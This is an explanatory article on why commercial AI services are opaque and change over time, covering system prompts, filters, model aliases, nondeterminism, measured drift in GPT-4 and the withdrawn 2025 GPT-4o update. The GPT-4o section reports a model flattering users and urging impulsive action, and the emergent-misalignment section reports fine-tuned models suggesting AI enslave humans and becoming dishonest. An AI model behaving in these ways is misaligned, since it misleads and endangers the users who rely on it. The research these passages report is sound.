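# Commercial AI systems whose inner workings are undisclosed and change, and whether they can be trusted

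## What a commercial AI service contains and what outsiders can see

A commercial AI service is software that a company runs on its own computers and rents out over the internet. The best-known are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google. Each is built around a large language model, a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. The network's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers it acquired in training. Customers send text and get text back without receiving the weights. They do this through a chat app or an API (an interface that lets other companies build products that send requests to the model).

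A commercial AI service, usually called just "the model", is a system with many parts. It includes the model's weights, the instructions the company adds to each conversation, filters, software that picks which model gets each request, tools such as web search, a limit on how much thinking the model may do, and the serving software that runs the computation. The company can change any of these at any time. If a hospital tests a service in March and finds it good enough, by June it may be relying on a different combination of parts without knowing it.

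### One request, step by step

When a patient asks a chat app whether two medicines are safe to take together, the company adds a system prompt before the question reaches the model. The system prompt contains instructions about tone, facts and conduct that the patient normally doesn't see. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models. It uses that version in some chats with web search turned off, and unpublished versions in other chats. A company can change a system prompt without retraining the model. According to OpenAI's *Model release notes*, the company made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026 by updating its system prompt. Developers who use an API write their own system prompts, and Anthropic's edits to its app prompt do not affect them.

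An input filter then checks the question. The filter is typically a classifier, a separate program trained to recognise forbidden kinds of request. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that the company added such checks with GPT-5 to stop people from getting hazardous information. When a filter acts, some outsiders learn more than others. A developer on Anthropic's API gets a response that is marked as a refusal and names the policy area, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Someone using OpenAI's coding tool Codex may get only a line such as "This content can't be shown", one of several messages that OpenAI lists. The company sets the filter and can tighten or loosen it on its own.

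The next component is routing, the automatic choice of which model answers. At its launch in August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 consisted of a fast model, a slower "reasoning" model and a router that chose between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed, and phrases like "think hard about this". According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router was continuously trained on live signals, including how often users switched models by hand. How it chose between models therefore kept changing. Fortune (2025) reported that many users thought GPT-5 was a single model. Four months after the launch, OpenAI removed the router for users on its free and $5-a-month plans and made its fastest and cheapest-to-run model their default, according to AI News' *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT's Model Router System for Most Users* (2025).

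Paying ChatGPT users now mostly choose their own model, but some automatic switching remains. Subscribers to the $200 plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro move to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. In the October 2026 version of that page, OpenAI added that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety". Users see only a label written by the company. In August 2026, users complained in the OpenAI forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* that the label on some answers named GPT-5.6 Sol while a technical field named the smaller gpt-5.5-mini. A reply said the team was looking into it. The thread is weak evidence of whether anything went wrong beyond a display error, but ordinary users have little else to go on. Developers can sometimes see more. If they set up a fallback model on Anthropic's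 API, the response marks each point where another model took over, according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*.

With a closed model, only the company can see or change the weights. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download, but a customer who rents a published model can't be sure that every hosting company serves the same thing. Hosts often store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory (called quantization), which can change the model's answers. For example, according to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), Together AI states that it serves gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, in a compressed format called MXFP4, while Groq doesn't disclose the precision at which it serves the same weights.

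Users have more control over reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model may think before it answers, than over any other part of the service. Paying ChatGPT users can choose levels from Instant upward. OpenAI decides how much computation each level involves and says in its release notes that it will keep adjusting these settings.

The model then produces its answer piece by piece, with a random draw for each, and an output filter checks the text and can act while the model is still writing. When the filter acts on Anthropic's API, the text ends with a refusal marker, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. If OpenAI suspects a user of breaking its rules, it may hold back the whole answer, run extra checks, and show nothing if the answer fails them.

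### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, with an identifier that should never point to anything else. An alias is a convenient name that the provider can move to a newer version, so a developer who wants the model to stay the same needs a snapshot.

OpenAI's API offers an alias called chat-latest, which follows whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI moved the alias in June, August and October 2026, announcing each move in its *Changelog* and recommending other models for finished products. Users cannot stay on one of those versions, because OpenAI's *chat-latest* lists only one snapshot, chat-latest itself. Abraham and Bucknall found that the Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat while the model behind it went through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

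A model's name doesn't always show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. In September 2025, Anthropic's aliases typically moved to the newest snapshot within a week of its release, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. The name claude-sonnet-4-5 is one of these aliases, and the name of the snapshot behind it ends in a date. But claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped the dates with that generation. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes confusion on this point as common. Even Abraham and Bucknall, writing on this subject, list claude-sonnet-4-6 among the aliases in one passage and describe that generation's identifiers as immutable in another.

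A snapshot also keeps only part of the service fixed. Anthropic promises that the weights behind an identifier stay the same, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change and occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. At other companies, the differences are not always minor. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how the service encoded images, which had made both models worse at interpreting them. OpenAI did not change the models' names. A developer who had measured their accuracy on X-rays on September 23 would have had to measure it again.

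In chat apps, a model's name identifies the version even less precisely. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 only for ChatGPT and left it unchanged in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, its product for longer tasks. For a while, one name therefore covered two versions. Providers also eventually shut down snapshots, and customers who pinned one then have to move to another version.

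### Why the same question gets different answers

A service can give different answers to the same question even if nobody has changed it. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the serving software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same input gives the same output every time.

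A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

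The cause lies in rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

A server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. With a different batch size, the chip may add up the same numbers in a different order, which shifts the probabilities very slightly. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are nearly tied it can change which one is chosen, and everything after that token may differ. So an answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. When He's team repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a single chip, the result was exactly the same each time, which counts against many engineers' earlier explanation that the chip's parallel cores finish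 in an unpredictable order. After the team rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Besides traffic, differences can arise because services store the computation for text they have recently processed and reuse it to save work. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) traces further differences to this reuse in an experiment that sent each request alone, so that batches could not vary.

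The remedy slows the model down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller model, a job took 42 seconds instead of the 26 it took with the ordinary software, though the team had not optimised its version much. *LLM-42* (2026) argues against imposing the remedy on every request, since most uses gain nothing from exact repeatability. It makes exceptions for evaluations, safety audits and regression tests (checks that an update has not broken something that used to work). These uses matter most for trust, and they make up a small part of a provider's business.

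Some variation is therefore normal on commercial services. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that outputs from OpenAI's API still diverged across thousands of queries with a fixed random seed, though rarely and at few positions. Developers can't lower the temperature on GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI does not allow a custom value for that model. A patient who asks about the two medicines on Monday and again on Tuesday, and gets different advice, can't tell from this whether the company changed the system. Finding out takes many repeated questions and some statistics.

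### Three problems that people run together

Complaints that AI is a "black box" usually mix three problems: the company withholds information about the system, the system changes, and nobody, including its makers, fully understands how the trained network arrives at its answers. Solving one of these problems can leave the other two unsolved.

A company can keep a version of an AI system unchanged without revealing anything about how it works. For example, in a post titled *Feature Request* on OpenAI's forum, a user asked for a dated, unchanging version of GPT-5's fast model so that published research would stay valid, and added that the system prompt could remain secret.

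Disclosure also doesn't prevent a service from changing. DeepSeek's public release notes record which model deepseek-chat used at each stage, but the product's behaviour still changed, even for customers who read every note.

Someone who downloads gpt-oss-120b and runs it on a private computer can inspect every weight, and none will change unless the owner changes it. But the owner still can't tell from those billions of numbers why the model recommends one medicine over another. Models that write out their reasoning before answering offer a partial view, but that view may be getting worse. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Conversely, a bank can fully understand its own five-term credit formula while keeping it secret and changing it every month.

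Two of these problems appear in a well-known 2016 classification by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who distinguished three kinds of opacity in machine-learning systems: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the public's lack of technical training, and a mismatch between the mathematics of large-scale learning and the way people reason and explain. Secrecy is the withholding problem, and the mismatch is roughly the problem of the network nobody understands. The lack of technical training matters here too, since a published system prompt or changelog is of little use to a patient who doesn't know what it is. Burrell's list doesn't include change over time, which became a pressing problem later, when millions of people began to depend on models that a handful of companies host and revise.

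### Kinds of access

What an outsider can learn about any of these problems depends on their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out terms that many auditors now use. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, an auditor can examine the weights and the network's internal activity, and retrain the model. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, code, internal tests and deployment records. Some forms of access fall between black-box and white-box, such as seeing the probabilities behind each token, which GPT-6 Astra's API does not provide.

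Ordinary customers have black-box access, which, as Casper and colleagues point out, doesn't let them study a filter separately from the rest of the system. If the service declines to discuss the two medicines, the cause may be the weights, the system prompt or a classifier, and unless the company labels the refusal, the tester has to guess. White-box access or deployment records would help identify the cause, but inspecting them shows little about what the company serves a month later.

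### Why companies keep secrets and keep updating

Companies have stronger reasons to keep the weights secret than any other part of the system. Training a leading model is very expensive, and a competitor who obtained the weights would get the product for free. A thief could also run the model without filters, which matters more as models become more dangerous. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company has therefore isolated its development systems more strictly and encrypts saved copies of the model.

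Competitors can also copy a model without stealing it, by training their own model on its answers. Token probabilities make this easier, which may be why some services withhold them (OpenAI gave no reason in its changelog for withholding Astra's). The argument for keeping filters secret is that it helps prevent misuse, since someone who knows exactly what a classifier detects can word a request to get past it.

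These arguments don't justify everything companies keep secret. Anthropic has stayed in business while publishing one of its system prompts. None of the chatbot providers in Abraham and Bucknall's 2026 survey disclosed which dated snapshot answered a question in a chat app, though it is hard to see what a thief or a copier would gain from knowing. The risk of theft doesn't rule out inspection either, since Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors run whatever tests they like on a model but cannot copy its weights. Some companies have also opposed inspection in principle. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google asserted that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

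Companies mostly have good reasons for frequent updates. Updates fix bugs, and a customer whose copy of GPT-6 Sol had been frozen on September 24 would have kept the faulty image reading. Newer versions are also often more accurate. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reports that, in its own tests on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common with the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. Companies also have to update filters to keep up with new forms of misuse. Keeping old versions running costs money for machines and staff, though the reasons OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives for retiring a group of older models in 2025 are reliability, a simpler choice for developers and declining use.

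A patient asking about medicines would probably be worse off with a service that never changed. But none of these reasons for updating is a reason to do it without telling users. When OpenAI fixed the image bug, it listed the fix in its changelog and advised developers who use images to rerun their tests.

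## GPT-4 between March and June 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by early summer many users were convinced it had got worse. Some suspected that the company was cutting its computing costs. On July 13, Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product, denied on Twitter that the company had made GPT-4 "dumber". He guessed that people notice more flaws in a model when they use it more heavily, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI: "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber"*.

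Five days later, three computer scientists at Stanford and Berkeley published the first widely noticed measurement of drift in a commercial language model. Drift is a measurable change over time in how a service behaves under the same name. An earlier project that recorded ChatGPT's answers had found mostly shifts of under 5%. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported far larger ones.

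### Two versions, the same questions

At the time, OpenAI's API offered two dated snapshots of GPT-4, one from March (gpt-4-0314) and one from June (gpt-4-0613). Chen's team sent both the same questions, with no system prompt of their own and a temperature of 0.1 to keep randomness low. They did the same with the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5, an older model. The first version of the paper had four tasks, and a revised version later that year had eight:

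| Task (number of questions) | What the percentage measures | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prime or composite (1,000) | Correct answers | 84% → 51% | 50% → 76% |
| Counting "happy numbers" (500) | Correct answers | 84% → 35% | 31% → 48% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Questions answered directly | 21% → 5% | 2% → 8% |
| Opinion polls (1,506) | Questions answered directly | 98% → 23% | 94% → 97% |
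| Questions needing several Wikipedia look-ups (7,405) | Exact matches with the right answer | 1% → 38% | 23% → 14% |
| Writing code (50) | Answers that ran and passed the tests | 52% → 10% | 22% → 2% |
| US medical licensing exam (340) | Correct answers | 87% → 82% | 54% → 55% |
| Visual puzzles (467) | Exact matches with the right answer | 25% → 27% | 11% → 14% |

Some of these changes are hard to call better or worse. OpenAI presumably wanted GPT-4 to answer fewer sensitive questions, such as how to make money by breaking the law. The June version was also more resistant to a popular jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's restrictions). With the jailbreak, it answered 31% of the sensitive questions, down from 78% for the March version. But the June version explained its refusals less.

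Randomness accounts for only a small part of the drift. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to poll questions between March and June. When Chen's team ran each version twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's answers differed between runs.

On the medical exam, GPT-4's score fell by less than five points, but about 12% of its answers changed because the June version corrected some mistakes and made new ones. A hospital that compared only the two scores would have missed most of these changes.

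Despite its title, the study provides little evidence about the complaints that preceded it. Chen's team tested the API, but many of the complaints were about the ChatGPT app, where OpenAI regularly adjusted how the model was integrated.

### The prime-number test

A typical question was "Is 17077 a prime number?", followed by an instruction to think step by step and then answer yes or no. The first version of the paper used 500 numbers. GPT-4 got 97.6% of them right in March and 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5 rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. These figures made headlines, and in the Fortune article *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem*, Confino (2023) wrote that the researchers had asked about 17077 repeatedly, though it was only one of the 500 numbers.

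All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering yes. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ran the same models on 500 composite numbers. Each was the product of two primes, neither below 30, so that shortcuts such as checking the last digit would not work. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 switched the other way. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four models were guessing.

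The table below compares GPT-4 with two imaginary models that know nothing about primes. One always answers "prime" and the other always answers "composite".

| Test set | Always "prime" | Always "composite" | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 primes | 100% | 0% | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 0% | 100% | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 numbers | 50% | 50% | 84.0% | 51.1% |

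If a company replaced the first imaginary model with the second, the score on a test made up only of primes would fall from 100% to 0%, though no ability had been lost. The score on the full set would stay at 50%.

The figures for GPT-4 come from the revised paper, in which Chen and colleagues cited the critique and added 500 composites. The June version behaved almost exactly like a model that always answers "composite". The March version did better than a model that always answers "prime", since it recognised 70% of the composites. These composites were easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's. Chen's team drew them at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which are even or end in 5. A model that answered "composite" for numbers that are even or end in 5, and "prime" for all others, would score about 84% on the whole test, the same as GPT-4 in March. The test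 therefore gives little evidence that GPT-4 had a deeper skill, though it doesn't rule one out.

The June version had also stopped writing out its reasoning. Its answers averaged 4 characters, against 638 in March, even though the prompt asked for steps. Without that request, the March version scored only 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the March version's lead came from the steps. Narayanan and Kapoor confirmed that the steps had disappeared but thought the steps had been largely for show. To test 19997, for example, the March version listed the possible divisors and wrote that none of them worked, without doing the divisions.

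GPT-4's decline on happy numbers is harder to explain away. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. Chen's team asked GPT-4 to count the happy numbers in short ranges. Its accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June, and a switch between "yes" and "no" can't be the reason, because the answer is a count. When the team left out the request for steps, the March version got 27.0% and the June version 32.0%. The March version could evidently do these sums if it wrote them out, and the June version no longer wrote them out when asked. This test, which the first version of the paper didn't include, is better evidence of a practical loss than the figures that made the headlines.

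### The code test

For the code test, Chen's team took 50 recent problems from the "easy" section of LeetCode, a website of programming exercises with an automatic judge. They asked for only the code and sent each answer to the judge unedited. An answer counted as "directly executable" if the judge accepted it, meaning that it was valid Python and passed the problem's tests.

The June version put three backticks and the word "python" before its code, and three more backticks after it. Chat apps use these marks to show code in a separate box, but Python treats them as an error. The judge therefore rejected the whole answer, however good the code inside was. For the revised paper, Chen's team removed everything that wasn't code and submitted the answers again:

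| Answers accepted by the judge | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As the model wrote them | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| With the extra text removed | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

So GPT-4's code had improved. An outside recount, quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, gave the same result. The judge accepted 26 of the 50 March answers and only 5 of the June answers as written, but it accepted 35 of the June answers once the formatting was fixed. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same point about formatting. They also said the researchers never checked whether the code was correct, which was not quite right because the judge did run tests. But most of the June answers failed because of their formatting, before their logic could be tested.

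Chen and colleagues still count the extra text as a fault, because the prompt asked for code only and a program that runs the answer directly would crash.

Formatting also helps explain GPT-4's largest gain, which was on questions that needed several Wikipedia look-ups. Chen's team ran these through LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, which requires each answer to be in a fixed format. In one example, the March version correctly found that two politicians were both Democrats but gave its answer in the wrong format, so LangChain returned an error.

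### Changed behaviour and lost capability

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly objected that people had confused capability with behaviour. A model's capability is what it can do given a suitable prompt, and its behaviour is what it does with a particular prompt. In their account, a model gets its capabilities mostly from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, which companies don't repeat for the same model. Companies regularly repeat the cheaper stage that follows, fine-tuning, which shapes the model's behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected GPT-4's capabilities to stay much the same while its behaviour changed, and found nothing in the paper to contradict this.

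GPT-4 had clearly kept the ability measured by the code test, since it reappeared once someone deleted the backticks. GPT-4 probably never had much ability to identify primes. The happy numbers test leaves open whether an ability was lost. In a talk in October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor said that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out GPT-4's abilities, which may well be true here too. But an outsider can only show that an ability has survived by finding a prompt that brings it out. If every prompt they try fails, the ability may be gone, or nobody may have found the right prompt yet.

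A business that depends on the model can suffer either way. Developers find prompts that work by trial and error, then write software that expects answers in a certain form. Chen's team showed that a small change in form can break this software. When they asked for a yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version still used brackets but began the answer with a capital letter. A person would hardly notice, but a program searching for the exact text "[yes]" would find nothing. A clinic that used such a program to flag dangerous combinations of medicines could stop getting warnings, even if the model's medical knowledge was as good as before.

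Vishal Misra, a Columbia University computer scientist who had built data interfaces with GPT, described this risk in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. He said developers come to trust a certain behaviour, it changes without their knowing, and the application built on it starts to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that this was a serious problem. They also noted that the paper contained no evidence that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse on purpose to save money, and Zaharia confirmed that the researchers weren't suggesting it had.

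### What OpenAI told developers

OpenAI announced the June version in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), published on June 13. The company named the new snapshot and said the alias gpt-4 would move to it on June 27, so developers who used the alias had two weeks to prepare. In the post, OpenAI promoted the new version's ability to call outside software but didn't warn developers that the model might skip its reasoning or wrap code in backticks.

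After the study appeared, Logan Kilpatrick, OpenAI's head of developer relations, wrote that the team was "aware of the reported regressions and looking into it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Research paper suggests OpenAI’s GPT-4 may have become less accurate* (2023). On July 20, OpenAI added a note to its June post saying that most of its measures had improved but that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". OpenAI gave this as its reason for letting API customers choose a dated version, but didn't say which tasks had got worse. The note was more candid than Welinder's tweet a week earlier, in which he had claimed that each new version was smarter than the last.

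The developer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had declined, but thought the missing release notes might be the most important part of the story. In Willison (2023), *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, he asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed in undocumented ways every few months.

Dated versions solved part of this problem. A developer who asked for gpt-4-0314 instead of gpt-4 kept the March model, and OpenAI promised not to make changes that affected its outputs. But the company had planned to shut that snapshot down on September 13, 2023, three months after announcing its replacement. After customers complained, OpenAI extended the deadline to at least June 2024 in its July note. OpenAI still changes which model some of its aliases point to. It now gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally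 available model, unless safety or legal reasons require less, and advises developers to try representative requests on both the old and new models before they switch.

Chen and colleagues recommended that companies relying on such services keep testing them, and researchers have since developed statistical methods for doing so. The original comparison can no longer be repeated through the ordinary API, because OpenAI shut down gpt-4-0314 in March 2026. But Chen and colleagues had published their prompts and the models' answers, so outsiders could count the code results again.

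## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Willison complained that GPT-4 lacked release notes, but even complete documentation of an update, down to the training data, may not be enough to predict its effects. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company had all of that documentation but failed to predict the result, and it withdrew the update within days.

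The update made ChatGPT sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from that post and an earlier, shorter one. They include some unflattering admissions but no measurements of how sycophantic the model became.

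### What OpenAI changed

Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. For such updates, staff often test many small training changes separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate it.

OpenAI trains the model partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets.

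The April update combined changes to the use of customer feedback, ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier chats, and the freshness of the data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone.

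An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. Suppose another change adds a second signal, also worth 20%, that scores the answers as the ratings do. Either signal alone would leave the honest answer ahead. With both, the main signal counts for only 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and the training starts to push the model towards flattery.

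OpenAI was still tentative about the cause after the event. In April, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a May post, OpenAI also cited the combination of changes in the update, but called this an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part".

### Testing, release and withdrawal

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

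OpenAI's required pre-launch tests did not measure sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.

The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the training. A model that had learned to please the users who give these ratings would therefore do well in the test.

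OpenAI released the update because users approved of it, despite its testers' vague unease. It later called this decision "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from usage data and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had expected the change to be fairly subtle, so it had not proactively announced the update to ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

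Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems of personality, reliability or deception block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to feedback from hands-on testers, to try some updates on volunteers first, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It has since announced some small changes, such as the edit to GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt. But OpenAI still decides whether a worrying test result blocks a launch.

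### Why the training record was not enough

The episode alone is weak evidence that nobody could have predicted the effect. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* describes sycophantic models as exploiting the quirks of the people who evaluate them, and a careful reader of OpenAI's plans might well have seen that danger in a reward for thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI may have just been careless. But such a reader could only have suspected a problem. The flattery could have been barely noticeable or bad enough to force a withdrawal, depending on how much each signal counted and how the changes interacted, and the way to find out was to train the model and test it.

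A more general obstacle is that a language model doesn't keep its behaviours in separate compartments. The same weights contribute to its tone, its medical answers and its code, so training that adjusts them to change one behaviour can move others. (A service can also go wrong while its weights stay the same, as Anthropic's did in 2025 and 2026.)

OpenAI had the same problem again with one of the optional personalities it had promised in its first post on sycophancy. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to the training of a personality called "Nerdy". A reward signal meant to encourage a playful style had tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. During training, the habit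 grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions as in answers with them. OpenAI's staff first noticed the goblins in November 2025. Although they had the whole training record, they found the cause only months later, when GPT-5.5 was already in training.

The mechanism that produced the harmless goblins can also affect accuracy. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) trained small open-weight models to file science and technology news under "Business". In the multiple-choice training questions, science was always option D and business was always option C. The models learned the new rule, but they also picked up a preference for the letter C, and their accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 7 to 11 points. Shuffling the options removed the loss. A full record of this update would have included the order of the options, but few readers would have thought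 to check it.

### Narrow training on insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues reported a more alarming side effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. According to Scimex's *AIs behaving badly*, the resulting model wrote insecure code 80% of the time. On a small set of harmless questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were malicious or otherwise bad, compared with none from the original model. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. Science Media Centre Spain reports rates of up to about 50% in newer models, and notes that the problem appeared more easily when a question was formatted like the training data.

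Betley's team also ran controls. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The second control shows a limit of documentation. Someone who read that an update contained 6,000 samples of insecure code would not have known whether the model would turn malicious, because that depended on the reason given for writing the code.

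Researchers at OpenAI then found the same effect with other kinds of training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a model trained on bad car advice that, when asked for ways to make money quickly, first suggested robbing a bank. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside the misaligned models that they named the "toxic persona" because it was strongest in text that quoted morally dubious characters. Adding the pattern to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better.

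One explanation is that the bad training examples teach the model to play the kind of character who would write them. In support of this, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a related pattern throughout training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. But in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues describe the cause as still contested. They also found that models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways.

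Researchers have reproduced the effect many times, but it is sensitive to details. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned a model by training it on risky financial advice. Training it on just 40 examples of good advice then seemed to reverse the misalignment and prevent it from returning. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's finding that 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign a misaligned GPT-4o.

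Most of these experiments used deliberately bad data, which a company would be unlikely to include in an update on purpose. When Wang and colleagues used natural data written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the training had made it slightly incoherent. However, there is at least one case from a commercial product. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a dataset meant to teach business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which became known after the model's release.

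### Can anyone predict side effects from the data?

Ye and colleagues directly tested whether people can use documentation to predict a model's behaviour. They showed machine-learning researchers 64 small training datasets and asked which behaviour each would cause. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, when guessing would have given 50%. An advanced language model was right in 86%.

Experts could probably do better with an ordinary update than the human result suggests, because these datasets came from an automated search for data with surprising effects. Given the language model's score, the data evidently contained clues that people missed, so documentation could become more useful for prediction as AI systems get better at reading it.

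For now, a trial run of an update is far more informative about its side effects than a description is. Usama and Qadir tried to forecast which answers an update would change outside its intended subject. They scored each forecast on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Forecasts based on a description of the update's purpose, or on similarity to its training data, scored between 0.42 and 0.58. Forecasts based on which answers changed in a pilot run, with a quarter of the training steps, scored between 0.85 and 0.96 in seven of eight cases.

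### Regressions behind a better average

Running an updated model doesn't help much if the company looks only at its average score, which hid most of the changes in GPT-4's medical exam answers. Suppose a hospital asks a service 100 questions about medicines before and after an update. It gets 80 right before and 85 right after, which looks like plain progress. A comparison question by question could give this:

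| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
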